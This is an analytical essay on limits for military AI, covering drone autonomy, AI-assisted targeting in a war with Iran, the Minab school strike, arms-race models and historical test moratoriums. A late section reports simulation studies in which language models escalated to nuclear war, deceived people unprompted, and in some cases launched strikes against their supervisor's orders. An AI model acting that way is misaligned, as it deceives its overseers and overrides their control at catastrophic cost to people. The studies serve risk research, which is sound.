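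Armies can also avoid jamming while keeping a human pilot. Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable that carries the signal, so there is no radio link to jam. According to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026), these make up 70% of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about 20%. The cable limits how far they can fly, so they can't replace a Hornet, but at short range a person can control them until impact.

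All this evidence concerns drones that fly singly or in small groups. CSIS found in 2025 that swarming was still limited to small experiments, and that no one had built a full swarm whose drones communicate, decide and adapt together. We can still estimate how long approval would take. One operator who spends five seconds on each of 200 drones needs about 17 minutes. Ten operators need 100 seconds, which could still be too long if an enemy swarm is already attacking. Directive 3000.09 allows an operator to approve an attack on a whole enemy formation, which requires only one decision.

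The Pentagon would lose more under a rule against sending a swarm into an area to attack whatever it finds there. The loss might be serious in a strait full of Chinese landing craft, but it would be smaller where the software can't reliably find or recognise its targets. Matviyuk of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center says in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) that automatic targeting finds fewer than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. Varenikova reports that telling friendly troops from enemy ones remains a major challenge.

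Ukraine is short of soldiers and fighting for its survival, yet it says that a human must make every decision to strike. If this rule severely weakened its forces, Ukraine would have one of the strongest reasons of any country to drop it. But Ukraine depends on foreign governments for weapons and hopes to export its own, so its public position may be stricter than its practice. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports a drone developer's claim, which Kyiv has not confirmed, that Ukraine has tested drones that were allowed to select and kill targets on their own.

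### A few minutes in a nuclear crisis

A rule that only people may order a nuclear launch forbids automatic retaliation. A missile takes roughly half an hour to fly between continents, and leaders might have ten minutes of that to decide. Automation could save most of those ten minutes, but a country that is sure its weapons would survive a first strike gains little from the extra time.

Automation would also add a risk that hardly shrinks as the system improves, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose a system judges the warning data once a day and mistakes a quiet day for an attack once in 10,000. It would be right 99.99% of the time but would still mistakenly order a launch about every 27 years. Such a system would have started about three nuclear wars since 1945, a period in which no country has suffered a nuclear attack.

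### A thousand targets in a day

In the war with Iran, AI mostly helped people produce targets faster. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, and electronic communications in one display. Officers use it to list and rank targets and to match each with a unit and a weapon. After an attack, Maven can turn damage reports into a new target list within minutes (Klare 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). According to the technology site The Decoder, the Claude model inside Maven suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

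American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. One person reviewing all of them without a break would have had less than a minute and a half for each, while twenty people splitting the targets and working around the clock would have had almost half an hour. After 38 days, the White House counted more than 13,000 American strikes.

Careful review at that pace therefore depends largely on having enough staff, and the Pentagon had been cutting the staff who did it. Its teams for preventing civilian harm had shrunk by roughly 90% in recent years, to fewer than 20 people, according to *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026), a summary of a Bloomberg investigation. Central Command, which ran the war, went from ten such people to one.

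Reviewing a target before a strike gives up the most military advantage when the target can move. A mobile missile launcher can drive away in half an hour, and a war with China would involve many of them. Buildings don't move, so analysts can check them weeks before the war starts without delaying the strike.

Some of the largest time savings from AI in Iran came from tasks other than approving strikes. Patricia Brennan, an Air Force officer, reports in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* that AI cut the time to get intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds, which made crews safer. A rule that people must select targets would not affect that gain.

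It is much less clear that the pace of strikes brought the United States closer to winning. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said his forces had achieved their military objectives in under 40 days. By July he was reportedly telling Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, but Iran was still attacking American forces and ships in the Gulf in late November, O'Connor reports. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, calls the AI-aided air campaign a failure.

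Nobody can test how slower targeting would have changed the war. Surprise probably made speed valuable on the first day, when the strikes killed Iran's supreme leader. But if a force runs out of targets without winning, it would probably have lost little by taking longer over many of the later ones.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. Counts of the dead range from just over 150 to more than 170, most of them children.

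The school building had once belonged to the military base next door. Officers at Central Command set the strike's coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to The New York Times (2026). They could have found the mistake in several ways. Builders appear to have finished walls and entrances separating the school from the base by 2017, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch and playground markings. The school had a website and appeared on Google Maps. In 2019 an analyst noticed changes at the site but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that senior officers ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence.

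Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry also told Bloomberg that some people at Central Command had relied too much on Maven, Torpey reports. Those users expected Maven to flag old or contradictory records, though it is unclear why. The site was entered into Maven with other candidates and came out as a recommended target for the first day. Palantir said it "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. In March, officials had told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* gave a similar account.

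These accounts are compatible. The old record was the original mistake, and it could have led to the same children's deaths in a war without AI. Maven's users trusted it to catch a kind of error it was apparently not built to catch, and the pace of the opening attack left them less time to catch it themselves. It is still uncertain how much weight each failure deserves, because the case against Maven relies on unnamed officials. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, although the officials said the report had been nearly complete for months. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, and in March Trump blamed Iran. A United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

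A rule that a person must approve each strike might not have saved the school. Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The House bill's rule that commanders must confirm AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI might also have failed, because the outdated record was itself a non-AI source. A rule requiring someone to look at a recent picture of each building would have been much more likely to save the school, and the check would have taken a few minutes at any time before the war.

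The military has since made changes of this sort. Central Command tightened its procedures and began using more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Palantir added features that look for inconsistencies and for reasons to reject a target, which have reportedly already caught some anomalies. A guardrail can therefore be an AI tool that works faster than a person.

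### When 99% accuracy means half the strikes are wrong

Even with current data, an accurate system can produce many wrong targets if real ones are rare. In a hypothetical example, a drone surveys 1,000 objects, of which 10 are real targets. Its classifier, the software that sorts objects into targets and non-targets, labels 99% of each kind correctly. On average, it flags 9.9 of the 10 real targets and 1% of the 990 other objects, which is also 9.9. If the military strikes everything the classifier flags, half the strikes will be on non-targets.

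Adding a reviewer who passes 95% of the real targets and removes 80% of the false ones would leave about 9.4 real targets and 2 false ones, raising accuracy to about 83%. The review would prevent almost eight wrong strikes but lose half a real target. It would also save the weapons wasted on those wrong strikes.

The result depends heavily on where the drone is flying. If 500 of the 1,000 objects are real targets, as they might be in an invasion fleet, the same classifier flags 495 real targets and only 5 false ones. Since 99% of its flags are correct without human review, a reviewer who wrongly rejects 5% of real targets would hurt the defence more than help it. The case for letting a swarm choose its own targets is strongest at sea during an invasion and weakest over a city.

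Military systems may also fall well short of 99%. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30%. Those figures are old for such a fast-moving technology, but serious errors have occurred since. Torpey describes an episode, reported in September 2026, in which American forces nearly boarded a Chinese-flagged ship after a chatbot wrongly told a special operations analyst that it was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran.

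Detecting a vehicle is also easier than knowing who is in it. During the 2019 raid on the leader of Islamic State in Syria, Maven's software spotted a vehicle that American observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor said that he and the two friends killed in the attack were farm workers on their way home. Shabibi (2026) recounts the case in *Maven's dawn* and finds no evidence that Maven's early use in Somalia reduced harm to civilians. Harm there rose after the software was introduced, but the military keeps secret which strikes used it, so it is unclear whether the software was the reason.

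### Reviewers who defer to the machine

The reviewer in the example removes 80% of the false targets, which takes time and a willingness to disagree with the software. A rushed reviewer might pass 99% of the real targets but remove only 10% of the false ones. Accuracy would then be about 52%, barely better than with no reviewer, even though the review rule would still formally be in force.

Researchers call the tendency to accept a machine's answer automation bias. According to Klare, Nilza Amaral of Chatham House warned that approving targets could become "a mere formality". Feldstein thinks officers already have far too little time to review each target. The Internet Governance Project says vague rules make the problem worse because nobody feels obliged to exercise independent judgment. It points to American police who arrested the wrong people after trusting facial recognition.

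This evidence is mostly warnings from experts, and none of it measures how often officers in Iran overruled Maven. The most direct evidence is that the Minab users expected Maven to find stale records, but that account comes only from unnamed officials. Still, the mechanism is plausible, and it affects both sides of the argument. A nominal review slows the military only a little but protects few civilians, while a serious one requires more people or fewer strikes per day.

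Larry Lewis, who advised the State and Defense departments on reducing civilian harm, thinks the debate over who decides is partly misplaced. He told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards, so the military cannot tell whether its tools are making things better or worse. These checks don't slow strikes, because they happen afterwards.

### If the machines keep improving

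Supporters of the guardrails argument can reply that today's error rates are a bad basis for a lasting rule. In 2024, less than 0.5% of the drones Ukraine ordered were known to use AI guidance, according to Breaking Defense (2025). Two years later, most of Ukraine's Hornet strikes used AI guidance.

The classifier example supports this reply up to a point. If the software is right 99.9% of the time instead of 99%, about 91% of the targets it flags are real even without a reviewer. The same careful reviewer now prevents only 0.8 wrong strikes and still loses 0.5 real targets. At 99.99%, the reviewer prevents fewer than 0.1 wrong strikes and still loses 0.5 real targets. The review rule, which gave up little at 99% accuracy, would then lose more real targets than it prevents wrong strikes, and some governments would no longer think it worth keeping.

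Two things slow this down. First, better object recognition does little to fix errors in the records unless the software also checks those records against fresh images. Second, CSIS notes that target-recognition models need constant new data from the battlefield because opponents keep changing their camouflage and decoys. The PLA would presumably save its best camouflage and decoys for a real war, so peacetime tests probably overstate how well an American system would do on the first day.

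A government can tie a limit to performance, so that the limit ends once the technology is reliable enough. It might ban a weapon from choosing its own targets until the weapon makes fewer mistakes under jamming than trained crews do, and repeat the test every year. Such a ban gives up little military advantage if the weapon is still unreliable. But this approach depends on honest testing, and the Pentagon's operational test office faces a proposed budget cut.

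The harm from being late also depends on what the limit forbids. Ukraine took about two years to get from ordering some 10,000 AI-guided drones to using them routinely, and a war over Taiwan might not last that long. A ban on research could therefore leave the United States without a weapon it needed. A ban on use is much easier to reverse. SkyFall is already testing interceptors that launch by themselves and software that picks out people, though its pilots still give the final order. Varenikova describes that last step as an ethical limit and no longer a technical one, so a government that dropped it might need little more than a software update.

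## Does unlimited military AI feed an arms race?

If a government can drop a limit with a software update, its rival has reason to prepare for that. Critics of unlimited military AI say such preparations leave both countries less safe. They argue that each side builds more because the other does and tests less because it wants to be first, and that faster weapons then leave both with less time to notice a mistake in a crisis. It is hardest to prove that each side builds more because of the other, since two countries can build the same weapons at the same time for their own reasons.

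### Who reacted to whom

The table lists the main American and Chinese steps since 2014. The last column gives the reason officials stated or the likeliest one.

| Date | Country | Step | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2014 | US | The Pentagon starts the Third Offset Strategy, a bet on autonomy and AI | Chinese and Russian long-range missiles |
| April 2017 | US | Project Maven begins sorting drone video with AI | More video than analysts could watch |
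| July 2017 | China | The State Council plans to lead the world in AI by 2030 | Mainly economic aims, with American AI plans as one model |
| July 2019 | China | A defence white paper predicts "intelligentised" warfare | New technology, and American pursuit of military superiority |
| 2023–2024 | China | The PLA publishes thousands of AI-related requests and contract notices | The aim of matching the US military |
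| August 2023 | US | Replicator begins, to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years | China's advantage in numbers |
| September 2025 | China | Drones and autonomous combat aircraft dominate a military parade | Not stated |
| January 2026 | US | Pete Hegseth orders faster adoption of AI | A military AI race that he expects to last |
| March 2026 | China | State television shows the Atlas drone swarm system at work | Not stated |
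| October 2027 | US | Target date for an Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating | Scattered drone programmes |

American officials have openly said they are reacting to China. When Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, she said it would help overcome China's advantage in mass, meaning more ships, missiles and people. The Third Offset Strategy, which Robert Work promoted, answered missiles that could keep American ships and aircraft at a distance. But both programmes responded to the size and reach of Chinese forces, so the Pentagon would have had the same reasons for them even if China had published strict rules on AI.

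The planned command is weaker evidence. DefenseScoop reported in December 2026 that the Pentagon aims to have it operating by 1 October 2027, according to an internal memo. The command would combine the Pentagon's existing drone efforts, so it may not be a response to anything China did in 2026.

Some Chinese military purchases are clearly aimed at American forces. A 2021 study of PLA procurement by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found growing investment in systems to jam and blind American sensor and information networks, which PLA leaders think are particularly vulnerable. CSET also expected the PLA to protect itself against the same kind of attack by putting AI on the weapons themselves, where it could run with little or no human help. American jamming could therefore push the PLA toward autonomous weapons, as Russian jamming pushed Ukraine toward terminal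 guidance. Requiring an American officer to approve each strike would not remove that pressure, because American jammers would stay in service.

The dates in 2017 fit parallel planning better than one country reacting to the other. China's national AI plan came out three months after Project Maven began, too soon for Maven to have caused it. Both came after March 2016, when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the Go champion Lee Sedol and impressed officers in both countries.

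The later procurement records also fit poorly with the idea that China was waiting to see whether Washington would drop its limits. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) draws on 2,857 notices of AI-related defence contracts from 2023 and 2024. Established defence companies led the work, but newer suppliers and research institutions also had a considerable part. A companion study covers PLA requests from the same two years. According to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, the PLA has been testing AI for uncrewed combat vehicles, cyber defence, ship tracking and finding targets on land, at sea and in space.

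The PLA sought these systems at least a year before Hegseth's memorandum, while the Biden administration was updating Directive 3000.09 and publishing its nuclear rule. Those limits evidently did not persuade Beijing to hold back. But they also did not stop the Pentagon from launching Replicator, so Chinese planners saw the United States adding drones while it adopted more careful policies. Nobody has yet tested how the PLA would react if the United States built less.

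Washington reacts to Chinese procurement too. In April 2026, McFaul and Bresnick drew on the PLA documents in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, two days before a House committee was due to discuss tighter controls on AI chips. Such controls may slow the PLA, or they may lead Chinese companies to develop their own chips. In the second case, each side's caution about the other will have increased what both can build.

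The war in Ukraine has influenced both countries' programmes. The Star's *How quickly is China learning from the Ukraine war's latest drone tactics?* (2026) describes Beijing's study of the war as the most systematic by any outside power. Chinese officers would still have seen cheap drones destroy tanks there even if the Pentagon had frozen its AI budget in 2022.

### Would China build anyway?

People who doubt that American restraint would slow China have a good case, mainly because of Taiwan. The Communist Party has claimed the island since 1949 and has never ruled out taking it by force. Xi Jinping set the PLA a modernisation goal for 2027, its centenary, and American intelligence officials say he told it to be able to invade Taiwan by then. An invasion fleet would have to cross at least 130 kilometres of water under attack from missiles and drones. AI that finds launchers, steers drone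 swarms or keeps weapons working under jamming would help the PLA whether or not the American military requires a person to approve its own strikes.

China's leaders also want AI for reasons that have little to do with a particular war. Lonergan notes that the latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. A government that sees AI as the basis of its future economy will train engineers, build data centres and fund laboratories in any case, and its army can use the results.

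China's official defence budget is consistent with this. It grew by 7.2% in each of 2023, 2024 and 2025, with no visible jump after Replicator. This is only modest evidence, because China doesn't publish how much of the budget goes to AI, and the PLA could have moved money from tanks to drones without changing the total.

But the United States influences China's plans for Taiwan. In 1996, when China fired missiles into the waters around the island, Bill Clinton sent two aircraft carrier groups, and the PLA has since spent heavily on weapons to keep such ships away. Chinese leaders chose the goal, but the force they need to reach it depends partly on what they expect the United States to send. A limit on the number of American weapons in the region could therefore affect Chinese plans. A requirement for human approval would affect those plans only if it made the weapons noticeably less dangerous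 to the PLA, and in that case an American commander would have reason to object.

There is some evidence that an American lead makes China more willing to negotiate. In *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), the former White House official Evan Medeiros says that Chinese officials "realize there is a gap in capability" and seem more interested in talking about AI than about nuclear arms or missile defence. Supporters of the guardrails argument can fairly say that restraint would have removed that incentive. But this supports having a lead more than it supports having no limits, because a military can be ahead and still have rules.

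Some of the strongest restraints on the PLA's use of AI come from within China. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* describes Chinese defence experts who doubted that AI was trustworthy enough and feared that it could start or escalate wars, kill civilians and fire on friendly forces.

DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026) reports that writers in PLA Daily argued that drone warfare is too fast for China's chain of command. They cited Delta, a Ukrainian system that gives frontline units a shared picture of the battlefield. The article also reports that American analysts doubt the Party will let frontline officers decide for themselves. If the Party does loosen its control, the war in Ukraine will probably be a bigger reason than the Pentagon's contract terms.

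The same reasoning applies to American programmes. Project Maven began because analysts fighting Islamic State had more video than they could watch, and Chinese restraint would not have reduced the amount.

### Is it an arms race at all?

Paul Scharre of CNAS argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that "arms race" was the wrong label for military competition in AI. Scholars usually reserve the term for rivals whose competition makes their military spending or forces grow unusually fast, as the British and German navies did before 1914. Estimates at the time put the Pentagon's AI spending below 1% of its budget. Scharre thought AI was more like electricity than battleships, since armed forces, like everyone else, were adopting it for many purposes. He still worried about the competition, because officials who believe they are in a race may field systems before those systems are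 safe.

Spending has grown since then. The Pentagon's request for fiscal 2026 included $13.4 billion for autonomous systems. That is only a little over 1% of the total, but an arms race depends more on how fast spending grows than on its share of the budget. Budgets are also a poor measure of software, because private companies pay most of the cost of developing the models that armies use, whereas navies have to pay for their own battleships.

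By a looser definition, an arms race exists wherever each side builds up partly in response to the other, and that is happening in some areas. The United States is buying drones partly to counter China's numbers, and Chinese jammers are meant to disrupt American networks. The evidence for a race across all of military AI is much weaker.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University is more concerned about the effects of calling it a race. In a 2018 paper with Stephen Cave, he warned that talk of an AI race could be harmful even if nobody was racing, because it encourages haste and makes careful debate look like weakness. His later essay *The Most Dangerous Fiction* criticises the claim that China is racing the United States to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues agree that China does not yet appear bent on such a race, and they note that a congressional commission nonetheless recommended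 a "Manhattan Project-like program" in 2024. This dispute is mostly about the most powerful general AI, and the PLA could still buy large numbers of drones even if it had no interest in superintelligence.

The best-known precedent for an arms race based on a mistake is the "missile gap". After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, American intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviets could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. In September 1961, helped by pictures from the first spy satellites, the agencies cut their estimate to 10 to 25 launchers. The Soviet Union had about four, fewer than the United States.

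The United States built 1,000 Minuteman missiles anyway. The false alarm also helped to create a real danger. Once American officials revealed how weak the Soviet force was, Khrushchev had a reason to look for a quick remedy, which was probably one of his motives for sending missiles to Cuba in 1962.

The same mistake is easy to make with military AI. China displays its drones at parades and on television, and its companies have a motive to exaggerate. Liang (2026), in *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors*, quotes one of these companies, the state-owned electronics group CETC, as saying that hundreds of drones flying together may look impressive without being effective in combat. CETC also says that China is moving from small demonstrations to large-scale use. Satellite images could show how many launch vehicles the PLA has, but not how well the drones choose targets.

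Governments can also underestimate their rivals. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, several years earlier than the CIA had thought likely. An American planner who cited the missile gap as a reason to ignore Chinese swarms would be overlooking this case.

### Racing to the precipice

Each country may test its military AI less because of the other, even if neither builds more. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the standard model of this danger, in which teams compete to build the first powerful AI.

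Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works safely.

A team gets 1 point if it wins safely, 1 − *e* points if another team wins safely, and 0 if any team causes a disaster. Here, *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

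Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If one of *n* teams cuts its safety level by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* points to it, so it gains *εse*/*µ* on average. But it would have won anyway in one case out of *n*, and in those cases the cut makes a disaster more likely, which lowers its expected score by *ε*/*n*. Teams keep cutting until the gain no longer exceeds the loss, which happens at *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or at complete safety if this number is 1 or more.

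With two teams, *e* = 1 and *µ* = 1, each picks a safety level of one-half, and the race ends in disaster half the time. With *µ* = 2, differences in skill matter more and skipping precautions helps less, so both teams choose complete safety. The paper's formulas also cover teams that know only their own capability and teams that know everyone's. For two teams, the chances of disaster are:

| Enmity and importance of capability | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows both |
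|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1, *µ* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row, the race is more dangerous when the teams know both capabilities than when they know neither. With that knowledge, the leading team is only as careful as its lead allows. If enmity is 1 and the lead is 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. If it were more careful, the second team could gain by dropping its own precautions and overtaking. Teams that don't know the race is close have no reason to make this calculation.

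In the third row, where the teams are less hostile and capability matters less, it is safer for everyone to know both teams' capabilities than for each team to know only its own. Lower enmity also generally reduces the danger, while more teams usually increase it. With five teams instead of two, the 0% in the second row becomes 60%.

American officials believe they are about six months ahead of China. The model predicts the most corner-cutting when the lead is narrow and both sides know about it, and Hegseth's willingness to accept "imperfect alignment" fits that prediction. A Pentagon official boasted that the department had integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release, which left little time for testing unless the Pentagon had already tested an earlier version. The PLA publishes too little about its testing for outsiders to tell whether it is cutting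 corners in the same way.

Washington and Beijing could still have reason to share some information. In the model, the danger comes from knowing how capable a rival is. Knowing whether the rival takes the precautions it promised could let both sides agree to be safer than they would be on their own. Armstrong and colleagues suggest such agreements and warn that secrecy could make them harder to reach.

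### Where armies differ from the model

Being late is usually less serious in military AI than in the model, which has one finish line and one winner. Armies introduce and replace thousands of AI systems over decades, and the second country to get a good interceptor can still use it. The exceptions would be a short war, or an AI so powerful that the first country to have it could stop others from catching up.

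Another assumption of the model is that a disaster harms all competitors equally. If an American drone loses track of its target and dives on American troops, the United States suffers most of the damage, so the Pentagon has a selfish reason to test that drone whatever China does. That incentive is weaker if the drone is more likely to kill foreign civilians than American troops. The model fits better when an accident could hurt both countries, for example by starting a nuclear war.

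The model also assumes that every precaution slows a team down and that an unsafe AI can win. Neither is always true of weapons. A targeting system that misidentifies half its targets may be deployed first and still lose battles, and a test that finds the fault improves the weapon. So for ordinary weapons, the model probably overstates how much corner-cutting a rational army would do. But armies also make mistakes the model leaves out, such as believing a supplier's claims or promoting officers for meeting deadlines.

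AI companies may fit the model better than armies do, because they compete to release the best general-purpose AI and can lose customers within weeks. If the Pentagon adopts their products within days, it takes on whatever risks they accepted to be first.

### Less time to notice a mistake

The third danger is that automated systems could escalate an accident before people can stop it, even if neither country builds more weapons or tests them less. Suppose officers need 20 minutes to discover that one of their drones has attacked a foreign ship by mistake. If the other side takes an hour to respond, the officers have time to call and explain. If both sides' systems respond to each attack in two minutes, they will have exchanged ten attacks before anyone knows that the first was an accident.

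Stock markets have had a milder version of this problem. On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped cut the value of American shares by almost a trillion dollars within minutes, though they recovered most of it in less than half an hour. Stock exchanges now pause trading automatically when prices fall too fast. Scharre has warned of a "flash war" between military systems, which would be harder to stop because no authority above the two armies could pause the fighting.

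A government may also find automation useful as a threat. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experiments in which people judged nuclear threats, suggesting that threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because humans have less control over them. If so, a leader who gives up the power to stop an attack gains influence in a crisis but also makes any accident during it more dangerous.

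### When language models play the leaders

Several researchers have used language models to simulate crises. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) had five models act for imaginary countries over 14 simulated days. All five escalated at some point, even in a scenario that began without a conflict, and in rare cases models chose violent or nuclear action. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 2, which are long out of date.

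The problem persisted in newer models. *Nuclear Deployed!* (Xu et al., 2025) ran 14,400 simulations with 12 models and found that some took catastrophic actions and deceived people without being induced to. Better reasoning often increased the risk. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reports that some agents launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. An instruction to wait for human approval is therefore a weak guardrail if the system can act without it. Denying the system access to the launch controls is a much stronger one.

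Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival nuclear powers in 21 games lasting 329 turns in total. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intended action and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. They could choose anything from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and the opponent did not learn that this was an accident.

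At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases accidents escalated GPT-5.2's already extreme choices to that level. The models never used any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent backed down only 25% of the time.

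GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. Its median peak on the escalation scale, where 1,000 means all-out nuclear war, was 175 in open-ended games and 900 in games with a fixed end. It won none of the open-ended games and 75% of those with a deadline. A military that tested such a model only in open-ended crises could have thought it safe. But the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

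*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) got much calmer results from a different design. The researchers wrote 151 scenarios and asked eight models for a single multiple-choice recommendation each time, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, no model recommended using nuclear weapons in more than 2% of its answers, though the models recommended nuclear threats in 8–22%.

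Part of the difference is that Payne's figure counts whole games rather than single decisions. His games averaged almost 16 turns, or about 31 decisions by the two players together. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games would include it, which is still only half of Payne's figure. His players also had opponents who threatened and deceived them, while the models in the benchmark answered one question at a time.

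The benchmark is more useful as a test of consistency. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, shuffling the order of the options. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions, and for 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who consulted such a model once in a crisis could not tell whether a second try would give the opposite advice. Models also chose a nuclear threat or attack in 31% of answers when advising North Korea, compared with about 10% when advising the United States, though some of that difference may reflect the countries' actual policies.

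### What the simulations leave out

These experiments cannot show how likely AI is to start a real war. Payne calls his scenarios "deliberately artificial", and a model that orders a nuclear strike in a game may be treating it as a game. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison. In an earlier US–China wargame, the models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts, but the game had no nuclear options. The benchmark's questions were all in English, and in another study some models recommended nuclear strikes far less often when reasoning in Japanese. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) explicitly avoids claiming that models behave like human leaders or states.

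Companies have since released newer models, which may be better or worse in a crisis. The models in these experiments played the leader or recommended a decision on their own, but in a real command they would be one source of advice among many. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including the United States and China, have also said that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

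The experiments also barely test speed, the danger that critics emphasise most. Players given deadlines in Payne's experiments knew when the game would end, but did not have less time to think. Better evidence about speed comes from people under pressure, such as Stanislav Petrov, who judged correctly, and the crew of the *Vincennes*, who did not.

One side can slow such an exchange even if the other refuses to. In the example of the mistaken drone attack, suppose only one country requires a person to approve each counterattack, and that person takes 15 minutes. The other side's systems still respond in two minutes, but they have fewer attacks to respond to. In the 20 minutes before the mistake comes to light, the two sides exchange about three attacks instead of ten. The slower country risks losing more ships if the first attack was deliberate. It could reduce that risk by letting its defences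 shoot down incoming missiles automatically and requiring approval only for strikes on the other side.

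## Has one-sided restraint worked with other weapons?

When a government limits its own weapons before its rival does, it usually hopes the rival will follow, or at least that waiting will do little harm. Governments have taken that risk with several other weapons, and in five cases we know fairly well what they gave up, how much it hurt them, what the rival did and how each side found out what the other was doing.

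Five hand-picked cases can't show how often one-sided restraint works. Historians write about restraint that led to a treaty or a scandal, and much less about limits that drew no response from other countries. Two of the five were also only partly one-sided, because the governments acted more or less together.

### Nuclear tests, 1958–61

At the end of March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was halting its nuclear tests. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes the pressure this put on Washington at a time when people around the world feared radioactive fallout. In August Dwight Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did too. All three countries rushed through some last tests, including 13 American ones in seven days, according to *The Containment of Underground Nuclear Explosions*.

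The pause lasted almost three years without inspectors. Scientists from both sides had concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton, and 90% of underground ones down to five kilotons. The governments never built that network because they could not agree on who would staff the posts or when inspectors could visit. Without it, a large test in the open air would still have been obvious, but a small underground one might not have been. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, an official history, records concern in 1961 that the Soviets had already resumed testing in secret.

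American scientists also worked close to the limit of what the moratorium allowed. *Hydronuclear experiments* describes weapon safety experiments at Los Alamos during this period, some of which released an insignificant amount of nuclear energy. They helped to find safety problems in existing weapons, but a suspicious Soviet official could still have called them tests.

By then the promises had weakened. In December 1959 Eisenhower said that the United States no longer considered itself bound, though it would give notice before testing. The Soviet Union had promised to refrain from testing only as long as the Western powers did, and France, which had not joined, began testing in 1960. In 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to resume testing, and Nikita Khrushchev's generals were pressing him to do the same. The Soviet Union resumed first, on 1 September, during a crisis over Berlin.

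The Soviet Union set off more than 40 nuclear weapons in two months, after preparing secretly while its diplomats were negotiating. The United States resumed underground tests within about two weeks but did not test in the atmosphere until late April 1962. Los Alamos Science (1983) attributed the delay to a lack of preparation. It also noted that American scientists had made substantial progress in mathematical modelling during the pause.

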